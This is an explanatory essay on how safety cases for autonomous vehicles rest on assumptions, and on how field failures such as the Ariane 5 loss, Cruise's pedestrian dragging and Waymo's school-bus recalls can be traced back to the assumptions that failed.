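# Revising a safety case after a field failure: how failed assumptions should change design, testing and safety claims

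## What a safety case is and where its assumptions lie

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and, more recently, self-driving cars. The definition varies little from field to field. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), written for builders of machines that make decisions without direct human control, adopts the common definition, which also requires the argument to make a compelling, comprehensible and valid case.

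A safety case applies only to one application in one environment, so a case for a car on dry suburban streets gives no reason to trust the same car on an icy freeway. Even within that environment, the argument depends on assumptions, for instance that road crews put out cones where the manual requires them. When a system fails in service, a false assumption may well be the reason, and the people responsible then have to work out which one it was and what else depended on it.

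### Origins and use

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Accidents did much to spread them. Britain made safety cases a formal requirement for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the Ministry of Defence added them to its procurement standard in 1996. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries: automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railways.

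These changes reflected a shift in how regulators worked. Regulators used to set technical rules, and companies showed that they had followed them. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met it. This leaves room for new technology but relies heavily on the quality of the argument. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had approached safety systematically, and that satisfying the regulator should come second.

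Sujan and colleagues report criticism that safety cases have encouraged a "tick-box" attitude. They also note that most safety cases are confidential, so outsiders can seldom examine them. There is also little proof that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work at the University of York, a centre of safety-case research since the 1990s, call the evidence for their value poor. They do not conclude that safety cases are ineffective, because researchers have hardly managed to measure the effect of any other safety activity either.

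Self-driving vehicles have their own safety-case standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which engineers usually call UL 4600. It comes from UL, an American standards organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories. The first edition appeared in 2020, and the third added autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Philip Koopman, the engineer who worked with Underwriters Laboratories on the first edition, described it as "a set of requirements and safety lessons learned" to inform what goes into a safety case. Much of the standard consists of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan compare to the question "Have you considered this?" in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024). The standard also provides for monitoring claims after launch, through safety performance indicators.

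UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and expects design teams to add to the lists of prompts. The standard is unusually broad in that it applies to an "item" instead of a vehicle, because safety may rely on infrastructure, services and support processes outside the vehicle. If a driverless car needs a feed of road closures to drive safely, the feed belongs in the safety case. The standard covers only driving without human supervision, so it doesn't address whether a person behind the wheel is paying attention.

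### Drawing the argument

A safety case starts from a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car does not enter closed lanes". Narrower claims together support this one, and they are broken down in turn until each is small enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test report, a hazard analysis or a software inspection, to support directly. The argument consists of these claims and the reasoning that connects them. The context defines what the claims mean and where they apply, including which car and roads they cover and what counts as a work zone. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.

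Engineers tend to draw this kind of structure because it is hard to see in long prose. They commonly use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s and draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers. A rectangle holds a claim, or "goal", and a parallelogram holds a strategy, meaning the reasoning that leads from a claim to the claims below it. A circle names an item of evidence, a rounded box holds context, and an oval marked with the letter A holds an assumption. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context and assumptions. The rules forbid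 loops, so no claim can support itself.

The working group defines an assumption as "intentionally unsubstantiated". An assumption, drawn as an oval, applies to the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to, so nobody has to repeat it lower down. An engineer who reads only the bottom of the diagram, where the test reports are, may therefore never see an assumption on which those tests depend. In one of the working group's examples, the strategy is to argue that the designers have eliminated all hazards, and the assumption beside it is that they have identified all the credible ones. If they missed one, the conclusion fails even if their work on the others is faultless.

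Assumptions can also be hidden in the link between evidence and a claim. A circle contains only a noun phrase, such as "track test report", and makes no claim. The unlabelled arrow connecting it to the claim above means that the report is enough to establish that claim. The argument can therefore depend on the belief that the tests resembled the real road, without an oval stating that assumption.

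Wagner and Carlan loosely adapt a distinction from logic. An argument is valid if its premises give enough confidence in its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. When an assumption turns out to be false, the argument may still be valid and its diagram unchanged, but it is no longer sound. This can happen even if nobody changes the car or the document, because the world around the car can change. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group likewise notes that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true, and recommends that reviewers argue against the diagram as well as read it.

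### A freeway example

The following small safety case, including its figures, is invented for illustration. A company runs driverless cars on the freeways of one metropolitan area. The top claim is that the car does not endanger people in work zones, meaning road workers, the car's passengers and anyone driving past. The strategy is to consider in order each point where the car can avoid doing harm. First, the car can take a route that avoids the work zone. If it doesn't, it can detect the work zone and keep clear of it. If it drives in anyway, it can stop and get help.

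| Sub-claim | Evidence | Written assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Planned closures: the car's route avoids every planned freeway closure | Six months of the car's closure map, compared with the road agency's published schedule | The agency publishes every planned closure before work starts |
| Recognition: the car detects any work zone missing from its map in time to avoid it | 300 staged work zones on a test track and 20,000 simulated ones | Crews set out signs and cones in the official pattern; the layouts in the tests resemble those on the road |
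| Response: after detecting a work zone, the car stays out of closed lanes and slows down beside them | Simulated runs that combine a work zone with a second hazard, such as a stalled truck | The software that plans the car's path receives every detection within half a second |
| Rescue: a car that enters a closed lane anyway stops, and leaves under remote guidance without hurting anyone | Timed drills with the remote staff | A member of the remote staff answers within 20 seconds |

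In GSN, the top claim would be a rectangle, with the strategy in a parallelogram below it. A row of four rectangles would follow, each with its evidence in circles underneath and its assumptions in ovals at the side. A real safety case would have many more levels. The failures this one guards against have happened. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which the robotaxi company Waymo filed with the American road-safety regulator in July, describes cars passing ramp-closure signs and driving between cones into closed lanes. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reported that Waymo was recalling robotaxis over closed freeway lanes again in November.

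### The operational design domain

The most important context in the freeway case is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of vehicle makers, suppliers, consultants and academics, uses the ODD definition from the engineering society SAE. An ODD can restrict the surroundings, geography and time of day, and require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. The invented car's ODD might be the freeways of its home area at any hour, at up to 65 miles per hour, in dry weather or light rain.

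An ODD is in effect a written set of assumptions about when, where and under what conditions a system will work. Hawkins and colleagues want those assumptions made explicit, because a car may otherwise meet situations that nobody considered during development. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. In their example, an office robot's domain description includes "walls" and "doors", but a laser sensor may not detect a glass door, so the description also needs to specify the material. The description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for "children" and "adults", because "people" hides differences that affect safety. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and eventually the analysis becomes unmanageable.

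If the company declared work zones to be outside the ODD, its safety case would not have to claim that the car can drive through them safely. The car would still have to detect when it had reached the edge of its ODD, because a freeway that is open at nine in the evening may be closed at ten. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require an argument that the system recognises the boundary and stays safe outside it. For the freeway car, that argument would need much the same evidence about signs and cones as before, and it would depend on the same assumptions.

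### Written and unwritten assumptions

The five written assumptions in the freeway case cover the environment, other people's behaviour, the remote staff, the car's own components, and how well the tests represent the road. The case also relies on many assumptions it doesn't state. What to list as an assumption is partly the author's choice. For example, the company assumed that crews follow the official cone pattern, so it didn't have to survey real work zones. It could instead have made this a claim and used such a survey as evidence.

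The table's entry on the environment records that the agency publishes every planned closure, but it omits the assumption that a work zone missing from the schedule will at least have proper signs. The schedule and work-zone recognition can fail together, because an emergency repair at night may be both unannounced and badly marked.

The assumption about crews covers how they lay out cones, but not whether the cones stay there. A crew may open a gap to let its own trucks through, and a car may mistake the gap for an open lane. The safety case also depends on what passengers do. As MISRA points out, people in a vehicle without driving controls can still choose the destination and operate the doors. Someone who steps out of a car stopped in a closed lane can defeat the rescue claim whatever the remote staff do.

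Driverless cars still depend on staff, and Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to define which responsibilities belong to the machine and which to a person. A delivery robot, for example, relies on someone to load its packages safely. The freeway case partly does this by stating that an operator will answer within 20 seconds, but it assumes that calls come one at a time. If ten cars reach the same unmapped closure, ten calls arrive together, and drills that timed one operator with one car don't show how long the tenth car would wait.

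For components, the half-second limit is written down, but no one has recorded the assumption that a later software update won't change the car's priorities. An update that makes the car steer more sharply around stalled trucks could send it into a closed lane. MISRA warns that engineers can build an "unsafe vehicle" from "safe parts", even with a valid safety argument for each part. Without the design of the whole vehicle, makers of a part often cannot tell how its behaviour will affect the vehicle's, so they have to make assumptions about that effect.

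The assumption about the tests is probably the hardest to check, even though it is written down, because "resemble" leaves open which features must match. All 300 staged work zones might follow the official manual and still have clean cones and good daylight. Hawkins and colleagues argue that nobody can specify every scenario in an open environment such as a city street, and that any scenario the developers miss will have no mitigation. They suggest comparing the list of scenarios with data from systems in operation. That would reveal missing scenarios, but only after a vehicle had encountered them.

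Many assumptions stay unwritten because no one organisation sees the whole road system. The road agency, the carmaker and the suppliers each analyse their own part and make assumptions about the others, "either explicitly or implicitly" in MISRA's words, and none of them is responsible for checking that these assumptions hold. MISRA thinks it would help if each documented what it expects of the others, such as what road designers believe vehicles can do, but it calls such openness "an improbable aspiration" because carmakers compete and guard their intellectual property closely.

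## When a field failure counts against an assumption

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions of safety in the main automotive standards, all of which leave room for some risk. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case sets the acceptable risk for the vehicle as a whole. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is called residual risk, and a company that launches a car has accepted it and therefore expects some failures in service.

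A surprise is an event in service that, according to the safety case, would not happen or would happen much less often. Suppose the invented freeway company has accepted in writing that other drivers will run into the back of its cars up to ten times a year. The fourth such crash in a year may hurt people, but it does not contradict the safety case. If one of the company's cars drives through a gap in the cones into an empty closed lane and leaves without touching anything, that is a surprise, because the company claimed that its cars stay out of closed lanes.

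An invalidated assumption is one that evidence from service has shown to be false or no longer true. A surprise in service means that something in the safety argument was wrong, but the error may be in a test report rather than an assumption. An assumption can also prove false without a surprise. For example, if a crew sets out cones in an unofficial pattern and the car detects the work zone anyway, the claim that the car detects work zones still holds, but the company can no longer assume that crews follow the manual.

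Near misses can therefore be as informative as accidents. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency services of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74 of its own. None of these incidents definitely harmed anyone. Robotaxis often interfere by stopping where they are when they can't handle a situation. This avoids a crash but can block a fire engine, so the reports counted against the assumption that a stationary car is safe.

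### Claims about rates

A single counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. It doesn't refute a claim about a rate, because a run of bad luck can produce more events than the long-term average. Suppose the freeway company claims that its cars hit a stationary object at most once per 10 million miles, and they then do so three times in 5 million. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the company should have expected 0.5 collisions over that distance. For independent events at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k events when m are expected:

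P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 0.5, the chance of no collision is 60.7%, of one 30.3%, and of two 7.6%. These add up to 98.6%, which leaves about 1.4% for three or more.

| Collisions in 5 million miles | Chance of at least this many if the rate is at the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

One collision would be very weak evidence against the claim, but three give the company good reason to doubt it. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2 to 17.5 collisions per 10 million miles, so the cars might be barely over the limit or far beyond it.

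The probability that the claim is true also depends on how strong the case for it was beforehand, so the 1.4% can't be read as that probability. Suppose an engineer was 95% sure that the rate was at the limit and considered only one alternative, six collisions per 10 million miles, which is the rate that fits the record best. Exactly three collisions are about 18 times as likely at the higher rate, so the engineer's confidence should fall to about 52%. A colleague who had been 99% sure would still be about 85% sure.

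The calculation also assumes that the company chose the 5 million miles before seeing the results. If the company tracks 50 such claims, each exactly at its limit, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will look this bad by luck.

The assumption that failures are independent is often the weakest part of the test. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, point out that every vehicle in a fleet has the same software defects, and that a blizzard or a street full of Halloween costumes can affect many cars at once. Three collisions in one dust storm are closer to one event than to three, so the 1.4% overstates the evidence against the rate, though the collisions may still refute an assumption about visibility.

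They also argue that a company generally shouldn't take credit for test miles driven before its last safety-relevant change. Suppose the freeway company updated its software after 4 million miles and all three collisions came in the last million. In that million, 0.1 collisions would be expected, and the chance of three or more is about 0.015%. Pooling the two periods would make the evidence against the assumption look much weaker than it is.

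Supporting a rate claim takes far more driving than casting doubt on it. American drivers averaged about 85 million miles per death in 2016. Koopman, Kane and Black calculate that a self-driving car carrying one person would need to drive 255 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate. With one death, it would need 403 million. Most companies cannot drive that far before launch, so they rely on assumptions for much of the safety argument, and on engineers' judgement about which failures matter.

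That judgement can be abused. Koopman, Kane and Black describe developers who discount each failure because they have fixed it or cannot reproduce it, so that no number of failures ever counts against the assumption. A company that did this would never reach the third row of the table. Calling an event an accepted risk after it has happened has the same effect, so the company has to record beforehand which risks it accepts and at what rate.

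### Four ways an assumption fails

Some assumptions were false from the start. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. The design relied on the position of a vehicle's front to predict well enough where the rest of it was, which was never reliable for articulated buses because they bend.

Other assumptions are true at first but become false when conditions change. The freeway company's crews may have followed the official cone pattern until the state adopted a new one.

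The developer's own update can also make an assumption false. Koopman, Kane and Black call one form of this "fault reinjection", where a repair introduces a new defect. In the freeway case, a release that adds processing could delay detections past the half-second limit, even if nothing on the road has changed.

Finally, a developer may carry an assumption from a setting where it holds into one where it doesn't. This often happens when engineers reuse a part because it has a good record.

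It isn't always obvious whether the world changed or the assumption was never true. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that became stranded, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. Crowds had overloaded phone networks long before, so an assumption that the cars would always have a connection was false from the start, even if the failure might look like a change in the world. The distinction affects how to judge earlier evidence. Test results from before a known change were sound when engineers recorded them, but if the assumption was never true, the earlier good record was partly luck.

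### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position in space and its movements. The system had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 carried two, one as a backup, with identical hardware and software.

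One function in the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need the function after lift-off, but its engineers kept it running, apparently because they were reluctant to change software that worked. The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767.

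The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They had found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value became too large to convert, and the backup unit shut down, followed a fraction of a second later by the active unit. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

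The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. It found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected. It also thought the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

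The same flight also showed that the designers were wrong to expect only random hardware faults. Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to its twin makes sense for random faults, but it doesn't help against a design error, because both units contain it. The assumption was just as wrong on Ariane 4, but none of its flights had tested it.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

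Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drew safety lessons from both, but warned that Cruise had commissioned them and that parts of Exponent's analysis are heavily redacted.

The crash involved two separate failures: hitting the woman and then dragging her. Exponent thought the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. Koopman disagrees. Exponent's own data showed that braking the moment she entered the lane would have prevented the impact. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing directly in front of it. Even if Cruise could reasonably have accepted the risk of the impact, the dragging needs a separate explanation.

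According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car was designed to respond to a collision often by pulling over out of traffic, and otherwise by staying where it was, depending on whom or what it had hit, where, and how severe the collision seemed. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software located her beside the car, registered a side impact and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software didn't recognize this because of an error in the car's map.

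The design relied on the assumption that, after a side impact, the edge of the road is safer than where the car has stopped. That is sensible when another vehicle has scraped a door, but not when someone may be under the wheels. Engineers call the aim of pulling over a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop intended to reduce crash risk, and that the risk may be far from minimal.

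It isn't publicly known whether anyone at Cruise had examined this assumption. Exponent reviewed company documents that justified where a car was allowed to pull over, but their contents are redacted. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) says it is unclear whether the company had tracked and accepted the risk or had never tracked it. Staff afterwards called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but they were discussing how hard it was to track a pedestrian thrown by another car, not whether it was safe to pull over. Koopman suggests that the design may have been a response to public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, Cruise replaced the false assumption that stopping is harmless with the false assumption that pulling over is safe.

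If Cruise had accepted the risk of dragging in advance at a stated rate, a single case might have been consistent with that rate. But in its recall report, the company describes the pull-over as a defect rather than the response it wanted, so it is hard to argue that Cruise had expected and accepted the dragging.

Exponent and Koopman also differ on which assumption failed. Exponent says the root cause was that the car misjudged where the impact had occurred. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a person should not move by itself until remote staff have looked. Koopman's diagnosis seems better, because sensors will misjudge other collisions in other ways, and a car that waits for help doesn't depend on judging each one correctly. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

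Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running. The Quinn Emanuel report describes it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, counts five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injury, though the two counts may cover different periods and vehicles. The rate helps show how much danger the fleet posed, but even a very low rate wouldn't make it safe for a car to drive off with someone underneath.

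California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless fleet two days later and recalled its software on 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). GM ended the venture in December 2024 (Mathews, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). It cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, and planned to merge Cruise's engineers into its own team (ABC News, *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*). Quinn Emanuel and Koopman both largely blame the suspension on Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, so the engineering failure doesn't account for all of these consequences.

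### Hard cases

A failure outside the operational design domain (ODD) can count against a safety case that covers only what happens inside it. If the invented freeway car crashes in a cloudburst, the crash is poor evidence about how it drives in the light rain its ODD allows, but it counts against the part of the argument that deals with recognising the ODD's boundary. Koopman and Widen, who note that designers traditionally left such limits to human operators such as pilots, would remove the reference to a given environment from the definition of a safety case. That would stop companies from dismissing awkward failures as outside the ODD, but it would also make their safety claim much harder to support with evidence.

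An operator's error counts against an assumption if the safety case relied on the operator not making it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator, whose job was to take over if the automation failed, wasn't watching the road. The human-factors website Visual Expert reports that federal investigators attributed the probable cause to the operator, but also listed Uber's weak oversight of operators and its lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors. The contributing factors matter more for a safety case, because people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention. An assumption of constant vigilance was therefore false from the start. If Uber had planned for some rate of lapses and provided a working backup, a lapse would have been an ordinary residual risk.

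When only luck prevents further harm, the result is easy to mistake for a success. The Cruise car dragged the woman 20 feet and might have dragged her up to 100. It stopped because her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a malfunction. The software still had not recognised that anyone was there. The company can't count that response as a safeguard against dragging people unless it had designed and tested it for that purpose.

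Checking whether an incident contradicts what the company claimed is a firmer test than asking how much worse it could have been. Almost any incident could have been worse, so a company that treated every imaginable outcome as a refutation would have no assumptions left. If the company claimed that its cars stay out of closed lanes, and one enters a closed freeway lane while the road crew is on its break, the failure counts against that claim, and nobody needs to estimate how many workers the car might have hit.

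## Tracing a failure back to the assumption that failed

Tracing a failure means working back from it to the claims and assumptions that must have been false for it to happen. Suppose that at 1:40 one morning, one of the hypothetical freeway company's cars drives through a gap in a line of cones, enters a closed lane and stops 200 metres further on without hitting anything. The company now knows that a claim in its safety case is false, but it doesn't know why. So far it can only guess at the cause, and the obvious guess is that the cones confused the car.

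Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004), in *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, proposed using the safety case itself to guide failure analysis because, in their view, the usual methods don't always reveal as much as they could about flaws in the safety argument. They described a lifecycle for safety cases, derived from it a framework for analysing failures and making recommendations, and illustrated the framework with the failure history of an air-traffic-control safety system. The example shows that engineers can use the framework, but not that it finds more than other methods would. Greenwell later developed the idea into Pandora, a method for finding fallacies that a failure has exposed in the safety argument.

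### From the event to the assumption

If a set of sub-claims and assumptions implies the top claim, and the top claim is false, then at least one of those sub-claims or assumptions is false, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, because a failed prediction counts against a whole set of beliefs at once. The freeway company has to use its records and some experiments to find out which are false.

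The first step in tracing a failure is to describe the event in a way that contradicts a claim in the safety case. For example, "The car entered a closed lane" contradicts the claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes. "The car misread the cones" works less well because it contradicts no claim in the safety case and already contains a diagnosis. If no claim matches the event, the company has found a gap in its argument.

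The company then works down the argument to find the lowest claims that were false. The road agency had published the closure, but the car's map didn't show it, so the claim about planned closures was false. The car's log shows that it detected the work zone 140 metres ahead, so the recognition claim held this time. The response claim was false. In the full safety case, it rests on narrower claims: that the software marks the edge of the closed lane, that it never plans a path across that edge, and that the steering follows the path. The log shows that the software left an 11-metre gap in the marked edge and that the car steered precisely through it. The lowest false claim on this branch is therefore the one about marking the edge. The company also has to trace the missing map entry, because the car would not have been there if the map had shown the closure.

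If the safety case exists only as prose, engineers may have to diagram the argument before they can trace the failure, because prose often obscures what depends on what, as *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns. Sometimes they check every claim and find them all true. In that case, the argument omitted something, such as the possibility that a passenger would step out of a stopped car.

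For each false claim at the bottom, the company asks what evidence supported it and why that evidence misled. The software had marked the edge correctly in all 300 staged work zones, and the test reports were accurate, but the test staff had laid every line of cones by the manual, without openings for trucks. Evidence can also mislead if a report describes an older version of the software, or records a success when the car stayed out of the lane only because another vehicle was in the way.

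The next step is to write down the assumption that connected the evidence to the claim. Here it might be that in a real work zone, the cones around a closed lane leave no gap wide enough for a car. Two checks help with the wording: if the assumption had been true, the tests would have supported the claim, and the failure would not have happened. "Road crews are careful" is too vague to pass the first check, and "The crew left an 11-metre gap that night" only restates the event.

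*Safety Case Development* gives an example of such an assumption. A design with two "lanes" (redundant channels) is good enough "so long as the lanes fail independently". The evidence includes calculations of how often the hardware fails. If both lanes fail together, those calculations may still be correct, but the assumption of independence is false.

The gap in the cones is still only one possible explanation. The cones may have been too dirty to detect, the detections may have reached the path-planning software late, or the latest update may have changed how the software joins cones into an edge. The company should list these alternatives before it tests the explanation it favours, and write down what it would expect to find if each explanation were true.

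It can then run the car's recorded sensor data through the software again. The first replay changes nothing and has to reproduce the failure. If it doesn't, the recording lacks something that mattered. Each later replay changes one thing: it fills the gap, cleans the cones, speeds up the detections or uses the previous software. If the car stays out when the gap is filled, and also stays out when the old software meets the gap, then the failure required both the gap and new software that no longer bridges gaps as the old version did. Once the car leaves its original path, the recording no longer matches what its sensors would have picked up, and a simulator has to supply the sensor data from that point on.

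### Waymo's school-bus recall

In a similar real case from 2025, an update disrupted an older part of the software. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then driven on too early. The recall covered 3,067 of its fifth-generation automated driving systems.

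Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had been in place for some time without causing the problem. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then moved off to get out of the way.

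| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then passes it |
| October | Waymo engineers, examining a rise in passings, identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent update outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches all affected cars |
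| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to conduct a recall |

Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the agency had opened its investigation because of a media report about a passing in Atlanta, also on 22 September.

The recall report explains the mechanism but doesn't set out Waymo's safety argument, so this reconstruction is inferred. The failed claim was presumably something like "the car remains stopped until the bus has turned off its lights and folded in its arm". The cars had begun to yield, so they had detected the bus. The lowest-level false claim was that a car that is yielding keeps yielding. The evidence for it probably included tests and road experience from before the August release.

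Two assumptions could have connected that evidence to the claim. The first is that the software won't treat a waiting car as being in the bus's way. This seems to have held well enough until Waymo's own update made it false. The second is that if the software ever does, the requirement to wait will still take priority. This was false from the start, but nothing had yet exposed it. An engineer would address the first by improving the predictions and the second by changing the priorities. Waymo changed the priorities, so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer outranked staying put for a school bus. This looks like the more robust fix, because even improved predictions will sometimes be wrong.

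The evidence for Waymo's diagnosis is close to a controlled comparison, because the same feature caused passings with the new prediction method but not with the old one. However, American schools return in August and September, so the cars would have met more school buses in those weeks whatever software they ran. Waymo says that the "rates" of passings rose, but not whether it divided the number of passings by the number of buses the cars met. The record of what the software concluded in each case is better evidence than the timing. The November update included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, so even if passings had stopped, that would not have shown which change was responsible.

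The passings continued after the update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen by January 2026. That total includes cases from before the update, but two happened on 12 and 14 January, and Talk1370, a local radio station, reported another on 25 March. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took up these cases.

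NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January. An unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. When the NTSB published this account in March, it had not determined the probable cause.

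Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had failed to fully address the issue. That is right about the top claim, since the cars were still passing buses, but the claim had failed this time through a different branch of the argument, so it doesn't follow that Waymo's engineers had misdiagnosed the autumn cases. On the NTSB's account, the January car moved because a person had given it a wrong answer, and nothing there suggests that it was trying to get out of the bus's way.

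On that branch, the assumption was perhaps that remote staff can tell from what the car sends them whether a bus's signals are on. This is also inference. If the assumption failed in this case, the picture may have been poor, the wording of the question may have confused the agent, or other cars driving past may have suggested that the bus was not loading. The agent may also have been careless. Waymo could test these explanations by showing the same footage to 50 other agents, and to 50 more with the passing traffic edited out. If nearly everyone answers correctly, the agent had a lapse, and the safety case needs to allow for a certain number of lapses. If half of them get it wrong, retraining one agent in Michigan won't help. Whatever the test shows, it may also have been wrong to assume that the car can act on such an answer without checking it against its own sensors.

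Waymo's chief safety officer responded to the NTSB investigation by saying that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, relays reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of illegal passings that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. These points help compare the danger posed by the cars with that posed by human drivers, but they don't help identify which assumption failed.

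### Root-cause analysis and CAST

Most investigators don't start from a safety case but use root-cause analysis, a loose name for methods that work back from an event through a chain of causes until they reach something worth fixing. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare cover several related methods, including fishbone diagrams, which sort possible causes into branches. They also describe failure modes and effects analysis, which dates from an American military procedure of 1949 and works in the opposite direction, from the failure of a component to its effects. That method would have been poorly suited to the autumn passings, because no component broke. The prediction software and the feature for priority vehicles each did something its designers had intended, but the combination caused the problem.

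Root-cause analysis is good at finding a mechanism, but it has no rule for how far back to go, and investigators may stop at a cause they already know how to fix. For 12 January, they could stop at "the agent answered wrongly", and the company would retrain the agent. Asking "why?" once more might lead them to the picture, the wording of the question or the design that let one word from a person move the car.

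Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Investigators using it treat an accident as a failure to control a hazard and don't expect to find one root cause. They first identify the hazard and the safety rule that should have contained it. They then draw the control structure, which includes everyone and everything that was supposed to enforce the rule, and the instructions and feedback that passed between them. For the January passing, this would run from the car's software and the remote agent up through Waymo's managers to NHTSA. For each person, organization or component, investigators ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for problems that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or a gradual loosening of standards.

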